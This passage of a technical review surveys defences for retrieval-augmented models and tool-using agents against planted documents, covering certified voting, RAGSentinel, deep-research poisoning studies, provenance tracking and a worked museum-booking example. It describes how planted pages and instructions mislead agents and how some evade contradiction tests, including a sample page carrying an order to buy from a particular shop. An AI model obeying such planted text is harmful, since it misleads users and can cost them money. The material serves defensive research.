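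The second guarantee allows the test to make mistakes, but at most a fifth of the documents may be planted. Let *m* be the number of honest documents, and choose a constant *μ* between 0 and ½. The probability that the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest documents must be below *μ*/*m*. The probability that it misses a contradiction between an honest and a planted document must be below roughly ((1 − *μ*)*m* − 1)/(2.72*m*). Under these conditions, the probability of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

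For ten documents, two planted, and *μ* = ¼, the limits are about 3% for false alarms and 23% for misses. The false-alarm limit gets stricter as *m* grows, falling to about 0.3% for 100 documents with the same proportions. A test with a fixed false-alarm rate therefore eventually exceeds the limit, and the theorem no longer applies, even though its guarantee is strongest for long lists. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures count all kinds of mistakes together, so they do not show whether the model meets either limit.

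The proof also assumes that the test's errors are independent, which seems doubtful under attack. If seven honest pages all answer "open", their answers are nearly identical, and wording that evades the test for one will probably evade it for all seven. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, almost no planted documents were selected until about three of ten were planted, but the simulations also assumed independent errors.

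Checking every possible set is quick for 20 documents, but each extra document doubles the work. For longer lists, the system draws random samples of two documents, favouring documents with higher weight, and has the model answer from each sample. It then builds the contradiction graph from those answers. If planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, the probability that a sample contains none of them is 0.9², or 81%. With 20 samples, the probability that at least half contain no planted documents is at least 97.9%.

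That last figure is a guarantee only if the contradiction test is perfect. With an imperfect test, the guarantee requires that at most a fifth of the samples contain planted text, and by the same formula the system would need about 19,000 samples instead of 20. The guarantee also fails once planted documents hold more than about 29% of the weight, because most samples may then contain one. Shen and colleagues give each page 90% of the weight of the page above it. The top four of 50 pages therefore hold 35% of the weight and the bottom 20 hold less than 4%, so the protection is strong against planted pages near the bottom of the search results but weak against those near the top.

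### What the experiments add

Shen and colleagues tested the main version with an instruction planted in either the first- or last-ranked of ten passages. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy in per cent on Natural Questions and its score out of 100 on biographies.

| System | Questions: no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies: no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
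| Plain RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Astute RAG | 59.0 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and its advantage is greatest on biographies, where a list of keywords is a poor substitute for the documents. The sampling version is less dependable when a planted page ranks first. In that case, with Mistral 7B and 50 passages, biographies scored 57.5 with the defence and 67.9 without it.

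Much of the benefit may not come from detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues reversed the test's result at random in half of the comparisons, making it no better than a coin toss. When the planted page was ranked last, Mistral still got 51% of the news questions right, compared with 60% with the working test and 12% with plain RAG. When the planted page was ranked first, it got 55% right with the randomised test and 49% with plain RAG. Most of the improvement with the planted page ranked last probably came from reading fewer pages and preferring those at the top, which neither theorem describes.

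### The same rule in merging and argumentation

ReliabilityRAG's selection rule amounts to a merging operator. If we treat each page's answer as one statement, the system keeps the largest consistent subset of these statements. It counts pages with identical text separately, whereas the simple version of the operator counts them once.

When a question has a short answer, the pages usually split into groups by the answer they give, and each group contradicts all the others. The largest set of pages without contradictions is then the largest group, so ReliabilityRAG becomes a vote in which search rank breaks ties.

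In argumentation terms, each line in the graph is a mutual attack, and a set with no lines between its members is conflict-free. Such a set also defends itself, because each member attacks whatever attacks it. The system therefore picks the largest preferred extension, which for the museum is {A, B, C} rather than {D}.

Merging theory would add a check that the whole set of pages is consistent. Suppose one page says that the museum is open on Mondays, another that entry is free, and a third that it never opens on Mondays when entry is free. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, so a test that compares only pairs would keep them all. A merging operator would also leave a tie of two pages against two unresolved, so that the system can abstain. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie in favour of the side with the top-ranked page, so an attacker whose page ranks first wins.

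Argumentation would add direction to the conflicts between pages. With reliability scores, the museum's own page can defeat nine old listings, while the contradiction graph treats it as one page against nine. However, answering from each page separately prevents a sentence such as "older listings are out of date" from discrediting other pages. When the model reads page E alone, it sees no older listings to reject, so the page contributes a single "closed".

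### A proof about vectors

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records how each document changes the internal state of a second, openly available model, rather than asking a language model for separate answers. The second model reads the question alone and then with each document. Each change in its internal state is a vector, a list of numbers. The system scales down unusually large vectors and subtracts the average of all of them, which removes what the documents share because they are about the same topic.

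It then finds the geometric median, a central point that a minority of extreme vectors cannot move far. Documents whose vectors point in a different direction from that centre, or from their nearest neighbours, get a high suspicion score. The main model receives only the documents with the lowest scores, at most half of the total.

The theorem guarantees that the half of the documents selected for the main model contains no planted document, provided that honest documents are the majority, their vectors lie close together, and planted documents' vectors point in a clearly different direction. The last condition is close to what a defender would want the theorem to establish, and checking it would require knowing which documents are planted. The theorem does not guarantee a correct answer, since five honest pages may all lack the needed fact, or the model may misread them.

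The conditions are also demanding. After the subtraction, the ten vectors add up to zero, so with one planted document, the average of the nine honest vectors is one-ninth as long as the planted vector. The theorem requires the length of this average to be more than 1.25 times the greatest distance between any two honest vectors. No two honest vectors can therefore be further apart than about 9% of the planted vector's length. Search results that differ in style, detail and quality may well fail to meet this condition.

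The method can still work when the theorem does not apply. With one planted document in ten, Quan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 3% to 11% across three models, three attacks and three collections of questions. But discarding at least half of the documents reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 76% with plain RAG to 61% with the method. With four planted documents in ten, still a minority, false answers began to outnumber correct ones.

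### How many pages can an attacker afford?

All three proofs need honest documents to outnumber planted ones, but honest documents only protect the model if they help answer the question. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 31% of the Google results for a Natural Questions item contained the right answer word for word, compared with 26% for news questions and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Some other pages may have worded the answer differently, but a typical list of ten results may contain only three useful pages, in which case three planted pages could force a tie.

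In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue that certified voting needs more good documents than real retrievers return. When Shen and colleagues tested several planted pages at once, they first replaced every page that lacked the answer with a paraphrase of one that had it. With four of ten pages planted, ReliabilityRAG got about 52% of the news questions right and RobustRAG about 26%. The comparison is fair, but ordinary search results would give both defences far fewer pages that contain the answer.

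Once most of the retrieved pages are planted, filtering can do more harm than good. Plain RAG would still show the model both the planted and the honest pages, but ReliabilityRAG would select the planted ones and hide the honest ones, and RAGSentinel would probably treat the honest ones as outliers.

The theorems assume a limit on the number of planted pages but don't address how hard each one is to plant. For web search, Shen and colleagues rely on the search engines, which have fought manipulation of their rankings for more than two decades, while Xiang and colleagues treat rankings as unreliable because attackers can influence them. Both have a point, but rankings presumably protect least on subjects that few pages cover, such as the hot-dog championship invented by Thomas Germain. In a company's internal document store, an attacker with permission to add one document can often add fifty.

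If a system knows who controls each page and gives each owner only one vote, much as Liu and colleagues propose, the arithmetic of the plain vote applies to owners instead of pages. Counting owners can reverse the result. If the seven "open" pages belong to two owners and the three "closed" pages belong to three, the vote changes from 7–3 for "open" to 3–2 for "closed". The new result is better if the seven pages repeat one old listing, but worse if an attacker registered the three "closed" web addresses under different names.

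### When honest pages disagree

A minority of planted pages can win if the honest pages contradict each other. Suppose three of ten pages give the museum's summer hours, three give its winter hours and four planted pages give the same false hours. The planted pages form the largest group, although six pages are honest. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority. They suggest that a future version could look for several large groups and present each view or ask the user what they meant, which for the museum would mean asking which season.

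A real change in the facts is harder to handle, because a proof that no single page can change the answer applies to true pages as well as false ones. Suppose the museum began closing on Mondays last month and only its own website mentions this. If the other nine pages are outdated, the vote is 9 to 1 for "open". This answer is wrong, but altering as many as three pages would not change it. Adding more outdated pages would strengthen the guarantee for the wrong answer.

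### Lies that contradict nothing

ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel both require planted documents to stand out. Shen and colleagues tried an attack in which the planted text made the model answer "A or B", where A was right and B was false. The contradiction test rarely flagged this text, because "A or B" is compatible with A. In the sampling version, a planted document that ranked first was selected 72.4% of the time, up from 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the final model usually answered A when given the planted text alongside genuine pages.

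A document that gives the honest answer when read alone, but misleads the model when read with others, would be more dangerous. The misplaced true sentences that Hu and colleagues studied come close, since they state no rival conclusion. ReliabilityRAG is exposed to such documents because it checks the answer from each document separately, then gives the model the full documents together. RobustRAG's proof holds even if the planted text contradicts nothing, because its last step never uses the passages together. For short questions, a developer could give ReliabilityRAG the same protection by returning the answer that the selected pages agree on, instead of having the model read them again.

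### Answers that no page holds alone

Suppose a visitor asks whether entry is free on the day the museum stays open late. One page gives Thursday as the late day, and another lists free entry on Thursdays. Neither page answers the question alone, so the model replies "I don't know" when it reads each one separately. A planted page containing the answer "no" then wins by one vote to none.

The results on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, are what we would expect from this example. In tests by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG answered 55% to 57% of these questions correctly with no attack, compared with 71% to 76% for plain RAG. With one PoisonedRAG text among ten documents, RobustRAG gave the false answer to 23% to 34% of them, but to only 3% to 13% of the questions in MS MARCO. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. That should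 help if the model splits the question correctly, but a mistake at any step would spoil the final answer.

Even for simple questions, one honest passage is not enough. The filter from Choudhary and colleagues has no proof, but it relies on similar assumptions and requires at least two honest passages that support the right answer. They add that no method can decide between one honest passage and one planted passage without outside evidence.

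### Should the model's memory get a vote?

An attacker who can only plant documents cannot change the answer the model gives from memory, so that answer is an obvious candidate for an extra vote. If it agrees with the majority in the museum example, the count becomes 8 to 3, and the winner is safe against two altered pages instead of one. If it disagrees, the count is 7 to 4, and the winner is still safe against one.

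How much weight memory's vote should get depends on how often memory is right. By Bayes' rule, a memory that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions should get about as much weight as 2.6 independent pages that are each right 70% of the time. Without documents, Llama 2 answered only 10% of the Natural Questions items correctly in the RobustRAG tests, while GPT-4o later scored 90% in the tests by Wei and colleagues, so a weight that suits one model could make another much less accurate. Memory also adds less if the model learned its answer from the same listing that the pages copy.

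RobustRAG already falls back on the model's memory when the documents support competing options almost equally. Raising the margin that triggers this fallback increased the certified score for Mistral 7B's biographies from about 46 to 51. But their score without an attack fell from 71.2 to 63.4, not far above the 59.4 the model scored with no documents.

Counting the model's memory as an extra vote doesn't help when a source claims that something has changed, because memory can't distinguish a real update from an invented one. A system could reasonably count memory for a question about the date of a battle and leave it out for a question about whether a museum opens next Monday.

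## How should a tool-using agent resolve such conflicts?

Most of the systems discussed so far receive a question and a fixed set of passages, and write one answer. An agent is a language model that repeatedly picks a tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking service, reads the result and decides what to do next. When two pages disagree, an agent can look for a third or check the museum's own website. But it also stores its conclusions, builds on them and acts on them, so a page with the wrong opening hours can lead it to make a paid booking.

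### When a tool contradicts the model

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) call a contradiction between a tool's result and a model's own knowledge a *tool-memory conflict*. They gave seven models questions from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Each model answered the questions twice, once told to use only memory and once told to use only tools. They counted any difference between the two answers as a conflict. The table shows five of the models, with figures as shares of all questions.

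| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

For GPT-4o, the tool was right more often than memory. For the smallest model in the table, memory was right and the tool wrong on 38.1% of questions, while the reverse was true on only 1.2%. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, so the small models presumably sent it the wrong calculations or misread the results. Cheng and colleagues list incorrect tool use as one cause of conflict, alongside outdated information and false data in the tool. An agent that gets a surprising result should therefore first check the request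 it sent to the tool.

The definition also counts some disagreements unrelated to tools, since a model can give two different answers from memory alone. Cheng and colleagues tried warning the models about misinformation and giving them retrieved documents, but neither resolved the conflicts effectively.

A tool can also work as designed and return false data. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested defences for agents that query a database about a company's software. When the database contained fabricated entries and the question pointed towards them, all nine models accepted the entries in every valid trial. Letting the agent cross-check with other tools cut the acceptance rate to between 0% and 25%. A warning in the standing instructions had no effect. Adding a devil's advocate to challenge the agent's conclusions did not help either, because it objected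 to true results as often as to false ones.

GPT-5.1 rejected the false entries when the researchers pasted them into the prompt but accepted them when a tool call returned them. A defence that passes a test with pasted text may therefore fail in a working agent.

### False conclusions in long research

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether false documents can still mislead agents that plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, varying the style and the authority of the supposed publisher. They kept 5,933 documents, all of which five models with search access had judged misleading. They then added a few at a time to the material available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three models. They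 counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

No report did without planted documents, but 54.7% did on average with one. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so the first document accounted for nearly all of the increase. The planted document's position in the search results made almost no difference.

Timing mattered far more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents were present from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. When documents arrived earlier, the agent had later findings to weigh against them. A developer could make the agent verify late material separately before using it, though nobody has tested that rule.

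The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading. They could recognise the documents as false when asked to, but often did not while writing a report.

On DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports failed without a defence, an instruction to verify important claims lowered the failure rate to between 37% and 57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the rate was 15% for the best model and 62% for the worst. The worst model did slightly better with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the planted document again and take it as confirmation.

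Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist. For these, as with Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship, there may have been no accurate page to contradict the planted one, so the failure rates measure gullibility as well as poor handling of conflict.

Zhu and colleagues gave the documents to the agents directly. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked whether an outsider's text could reach the agents through the web. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents, all using GPT-4o mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, especially Reddit. The agents also often retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic, so one comment on a frequently retrieved page could reach many reports.

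To test this without changing real web pages, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the summary of one such page, promoting an invented product or business.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invention, all runs | Reports that named it, only runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
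| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract presents the last column as a share of all generated reports, but the second-to-last column describes a user's risk. Naming a product is also not quite the same as recommending it, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial system, but they counted citations and found that 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-written pages, compared with three out of 748 in OpenAI's.

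Filters for unnatural text failed here, as they did against PoisonedRAG. Blocking eight user-written sites stopped the attack on those sites and lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of five. Zhang and colleagues still think blocking has a significant downside, because it discards real experience that their quality score may not capture. That concern is reasonable when the question is where locals eat, but an agent loses very little by ignoring Reddit when it looks up a museum's opening hours.

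### Why trust has to come from outside the text

Zhu and colleagues found that documents in the style of a research paper misled agents more often than social media posts did. An attacker can choose a document's style as freely as its claims. Kawada and Kellis (2026) generalize this point in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* by distinguishing three kinds of provenance. *Claimed* provenance is the origin stated in the text. *Role-based* provenance is the text's place in the conversation, such as the slot for tool results. *Authenticated* provenance is an origin that someone has established outside the text.

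Suppose a model decides how far to trust a message purely from the text in front of it, including any labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the message is genuine are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(this text | trusted tool) / P(this text | attacker).

An attacker who imitates the tool well enough makes the two probabilities equal, so their ratio is 1 and reading the text more carefully cannot help. Any extra trust the model gives to the tool's messages also extends to messages that anyone else writes in the same form.

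The solution is a signal that the attacker cannot produce. For example, the tool can compute a code from its message and a secret key, and the agent's software can verify that code before the model reads anything. The slot for tool results offers less protection than it seems to, because a search tool fills it with pages written by strangers.

Authentication establishes only who sent a text. Even if the agent's software records that it fetched a page from the museum's own address, the page may still contain a mistake. On Reddit, the address identifies the site but not the writer, so a useful record of provenance must also include who can edit the page.

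Kawada and Kellis give another reason not to leave such decisions to the model. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when given it as evidence. Asking a model whether a document is trustworthy is therefore a poor safeguard unless a program enforces the answer.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a simple way of putting provenance first. Singh's system stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new observation. It scores each observation from 0 to 1 on the channel it came through and on how confident its wording is, then uses the lower score. Hesitant wording can therefore lower an observation's score, but confident wording cannot raise it above the channel's score. Without that limit, false claims written in an authoritative style scored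 0.96.

In the main simulation, four trusted observations established a belief, and an attacker then contradicted it through a channel with a score of 0.2. A single false observation overturned the belief when the memory kept the newest value or favored confident wording. A majority rule kept the belief after three false observations but not after ten, while the capped rule kept it after 50.

The arithmetic explains why the defence works and when it fails. As in truth discovery, an observation with reliability *r* multiplies the odds on a yes-or-no question by *r*/(1 − *r*). At 0.5 the factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.55 it is about 1.22, so 50 repetitions multiply the odds by more than 20,000, enough to outweigh four sources that are each 90% reliable. This fits Singh's finding that the defence fails once the channel's score exceeds about 0.55.

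At 0.2 the factor is a quarter, so a claim from a distrusted channel makes its own content *less* likely. That seems wrong for an unknown web page, which is at worst uninformative. It would also let an attacker discredit a true statement by repeating it on a bad site. Giving unknown channels 0.5 would avoid this when there are two possible values.

The cap also reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a channel with a score of 0.3. The defence failed completely when false data passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's score. Preventing this requires software that keeps the original low score attached to the data through every summary and note. Singh only simulated such tracking, with channel scores set in advance, so the results don't show how well a real system could assign them.

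### Three designs with fixed rules

*Cordon-MAS* describes a system in which the component that writes the answer never reads a retrieved document.

1. An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, such as "museum, closed on, Mondays", each with its source.
2. An auditor sees only these claims, gives each one a risk score and rejects any that score above 0.65.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
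4. A writer answers from the approved claims or declines.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score of *I* × (1 − *S*), where *I* measures how much the answer would change without the claim and *S* is the share of claims on the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The auditor therefore rejects claims that greatly affect the answer and that no other document supports.

With one planted document per question, the system endorsed the false answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for plain RAG and 14.3% for RobustRAG. An instruction to look for contradictions had a much smaller effect in a separate test, lowering the rate only from 34% to 24%, even though the model noted the contradictions in its written reasoning.

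Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when nobody was attacking, and cost 2.8 times as much as plain RAG. Many of the questions it declined to answer were ones that plain RAG got wrong, so it answered only slightly fewer questions correctly (about 49%, compared with about 53% for plain RAG). Its protection also varied between samples of a collection of scientific claims, with attacks succeeding 2.0% of the time in one sample and 26.5% in another.

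The risk formula can let false claims through and lead the auditor to reject true ones. Suppose four planted pages list the museum as closed on Mondays and three honest pages list it as open. Half of the other claims agree with each planted one, so its risk is at most 0.5 and it passes. In tests with several planted documents that supported each other, 70.3% of the false claims got past the auditor. Now suppose the museum itself announces a real closure and no other page mentions it. *S* is zero, so the auditor is likely to reject the announcement if it matters enough to change the answer. *Cordon-MAS* suggests adding provenance to the audit, which looks essential on this evidence because the formula doesn't account for who published a claim.

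*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) deals with a later stage, when several agents write contradictory facts into one memory. An ordinary program decides which fact stays, without using a language model. It scores each claim by averaging how recent it is, how strong its verified evidence is, and how often the agent that wrote it has been right on that subject. It ignores the agent's stated confidence. If two scores are within 0.05 of each other, it keeps both claims and leaves the conflict open.

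On an artificial benchmark, 12.7% of the program's decisions replaced or rejected the right value in favour of a wrong one, compared with 23.3% for a rule that keeps the latest entry. But the program decided only 57.7% of cases, against 96.6% for the simpler rule. By these counts, leaving conflicts open is better only if a wrong entry is at least 2.6 times as bad as an undecided one. On a set of real questions, where the program decided only 20.6% of cases, a wrong entry would have to be at least 6.8 times as bad. The program's use of recency is also a weakness, because a false update, too, is presented as a change.

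A stored conclusion can become wrong even if every source was honest. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that checks a software library, finds it safe and stores that verdict. Weeks later, a notice announces that a signing key the library depends on is no longer valid. The notice does not mention the library, so the old verdict stays in memory. Their system, Tether, stores each verdict with a record of what it depends on. When one of these dependencies fails, Tether marks every verdict that relied on it as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

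In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this indirect way. An agent with Tether published 0.3% and made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Tether's rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the dependencies appeared in a different conversation from the verdict, because the model that wrote the records missed some of the links. It reached 30% when a weaker model wrote the records.

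Marking a verdict as unsettled is called contraction in belief revision. Tether's tests involved no attackers, and an attacker who could edit the stored reasons could make any conclusion look well founded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on how agents record their steps and found that they rarely reported protection against tampering.

### What the developers' own rules cover

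OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions inside tool results, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, has much the same rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not obey them but should take into account that the email contains them.

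These rules deal with planted commands, but not with whether the information on a page is true. Anthropic's document says Claude should use judgement about that. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. This is sensible, but the document gives no method for telling which websites are low-quality, and a page's appearance is a poor guide.

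### A procedure

The results so far suggest a sequence of steps. No study has tested all of them together.

| Step | Evidence | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat retrieved text as evidence and never as orders | Both developers require it, and keeping raw text away from the writer worked in Cordon-MAS | Tested, mainly on false claims |
| 2. Record provenance outside the text and let it limit trust | Singh's cap held against 50 false observations | Simulation only, with trust levels supplied |
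| 3. Group copies and give each group one say | Repetition sways models far more than it should | Helps if the grouping is right, but finding copies is unsolved |
| 4. Have the model state its own answer before it reads | Some models resisted a false sentence better after answering | Weak, because the prompt also changed |
| 5. Name the kind of conflict | Different causes call for opposite responses | Inference |
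| 6. Choose a rule to match | Each rule fails on some kinds of conflict | The rules are tested separately, the matching is inference |
| 7. Act, check, ask or abstain according to the stakes | Cross-checking cut acceptance of false tool data to 25% or less | Checking and abstaining are tested, the cost rule is inference |
| 8. Store the conclusion with its reasons | Tether cut indirect failures from 62% to 0.3% | Tested without attackers |

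Software can carry out the second and third steps before the model sees any page, so the model can still answer first. Recording that answer is useful even if it does not make the model more resistant, because a program can then compare the answer with the documents and detect a conflict the model might miss. The weight given to the answer should depend on the model, since Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

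For the fifth and sixth steps, a developer might start from these pairs:

| Kind of conflict | Rule |
|---|---|
| A page contradicts arithmetic or the meaning of a word | Treat the arithmetic or the definition as a constraint |
| The fact cannot change, like the date of a battle | Count independent sources, with memory as one of them |
| The fact can change, like opening hours | Leave memory out and follow whoever sets the fact, if software can confirm who that is |
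| The question has several readings | Give each answer with its condition |
| The sources hold different opinions | Report the views |
| A page makes a claim about other pages, like "older listings are out of date" | Give it no effect until a confirmed source supports it |

The seventh step is to decide whether to check. A check is worth making if the probability of a mistake, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the resources the check would use, measured in the same units. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is wrong and a check uses 5 units. If a mistake would lose 100 units, the expected loss is 20 and the agent should check. If a mistake would lose 10, the expected loss is 2 and the agent should go ahead without checking.

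This assumes that the check would catch the mistake. If it catches only one mistake in five, it prevents an expected loss of only 4 in the case with the larger loss, so it is no longer worth 5. Repeating the same search may well catch that few, as the checking agent in the DeerFlow tests showed. The attacker may also influence the 20% estimate, because a persuasive page can raise a model's confidence. For actions the agent cannot undo, the estimate should therefore depend on the page's provenance and not on how convincing it sounds.

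The agent can also check by asking the user, though this takes the user's attention. Asking works best for things the user knows that can't be found on the web, such as whether another day would suit. The user probably knows no more than the agent about the museum's hours.

### Booking the museum visit

A user asks an agent to arrange a free visit to the museum next Monday and to buy the train tickets. Before searching, the agent writes from memory that the museum is open on Mondays and admission is free.

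The search returns the same four pages. Pages A, B and C list free entry on Mondays. Page D states that the museum is closed on Mondays, that it charges for entry, and that older listings are out of date. It also tells readers to buy tickets from a particular shop. The agent's software records the four web addresses, none of which belongs to the museum. It also detects that A, B and C misspell the street name in the same way, so it treats them as copies of one listing.

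The agent ignores the order to use the ticket shop. For now, it also disregards the sentence about older listings, since nothing outside page D supports it. It doesn't count the model's memory either, because opening hours can change. A simple vote that included memory would have been four to one for "open", but the agent is left with one old listing against one page by an unknown author, which is not enough to settle the question.

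Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that Monday is wrong. The train tickets are non-refundable and a wasted journey would cost the user 100, so the agent checks. If the user lived nearby and needed only a free, cancellable reservation, a mistake might cost 10, so the agent would book and mention the doubt.

The agent has to check the museum's own website. It should take the address from a source that page D's author cannot edit, such as a list the developer has saved, and not from a link on page D. If the museum's page confirms the closure, the agent proposes Tuesday and looks up the price there too. Page D being right about Mondays would be no reason to trust its ticket shop. If the museum's page lists Monday opening and free entry, the agent buys the train tickets. If the site is down, the agent asks whether the trip can wait or move to a day that no page disputes, and buys nothing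 until it hears back.

Finally, the agent stores its conclusion with the reasons for it. "A free visit on Monday is possible" depends on the opening hours and the price, both taken from the museum's page on a given date. If the museum later starts charging, the software marks the conclusion as unsettled and the agent checks again before the next booking. None of this helps if someone has broken into the museum's website. The agent would then need a channel the intruder doesn't control, probably a phone call to the museum.
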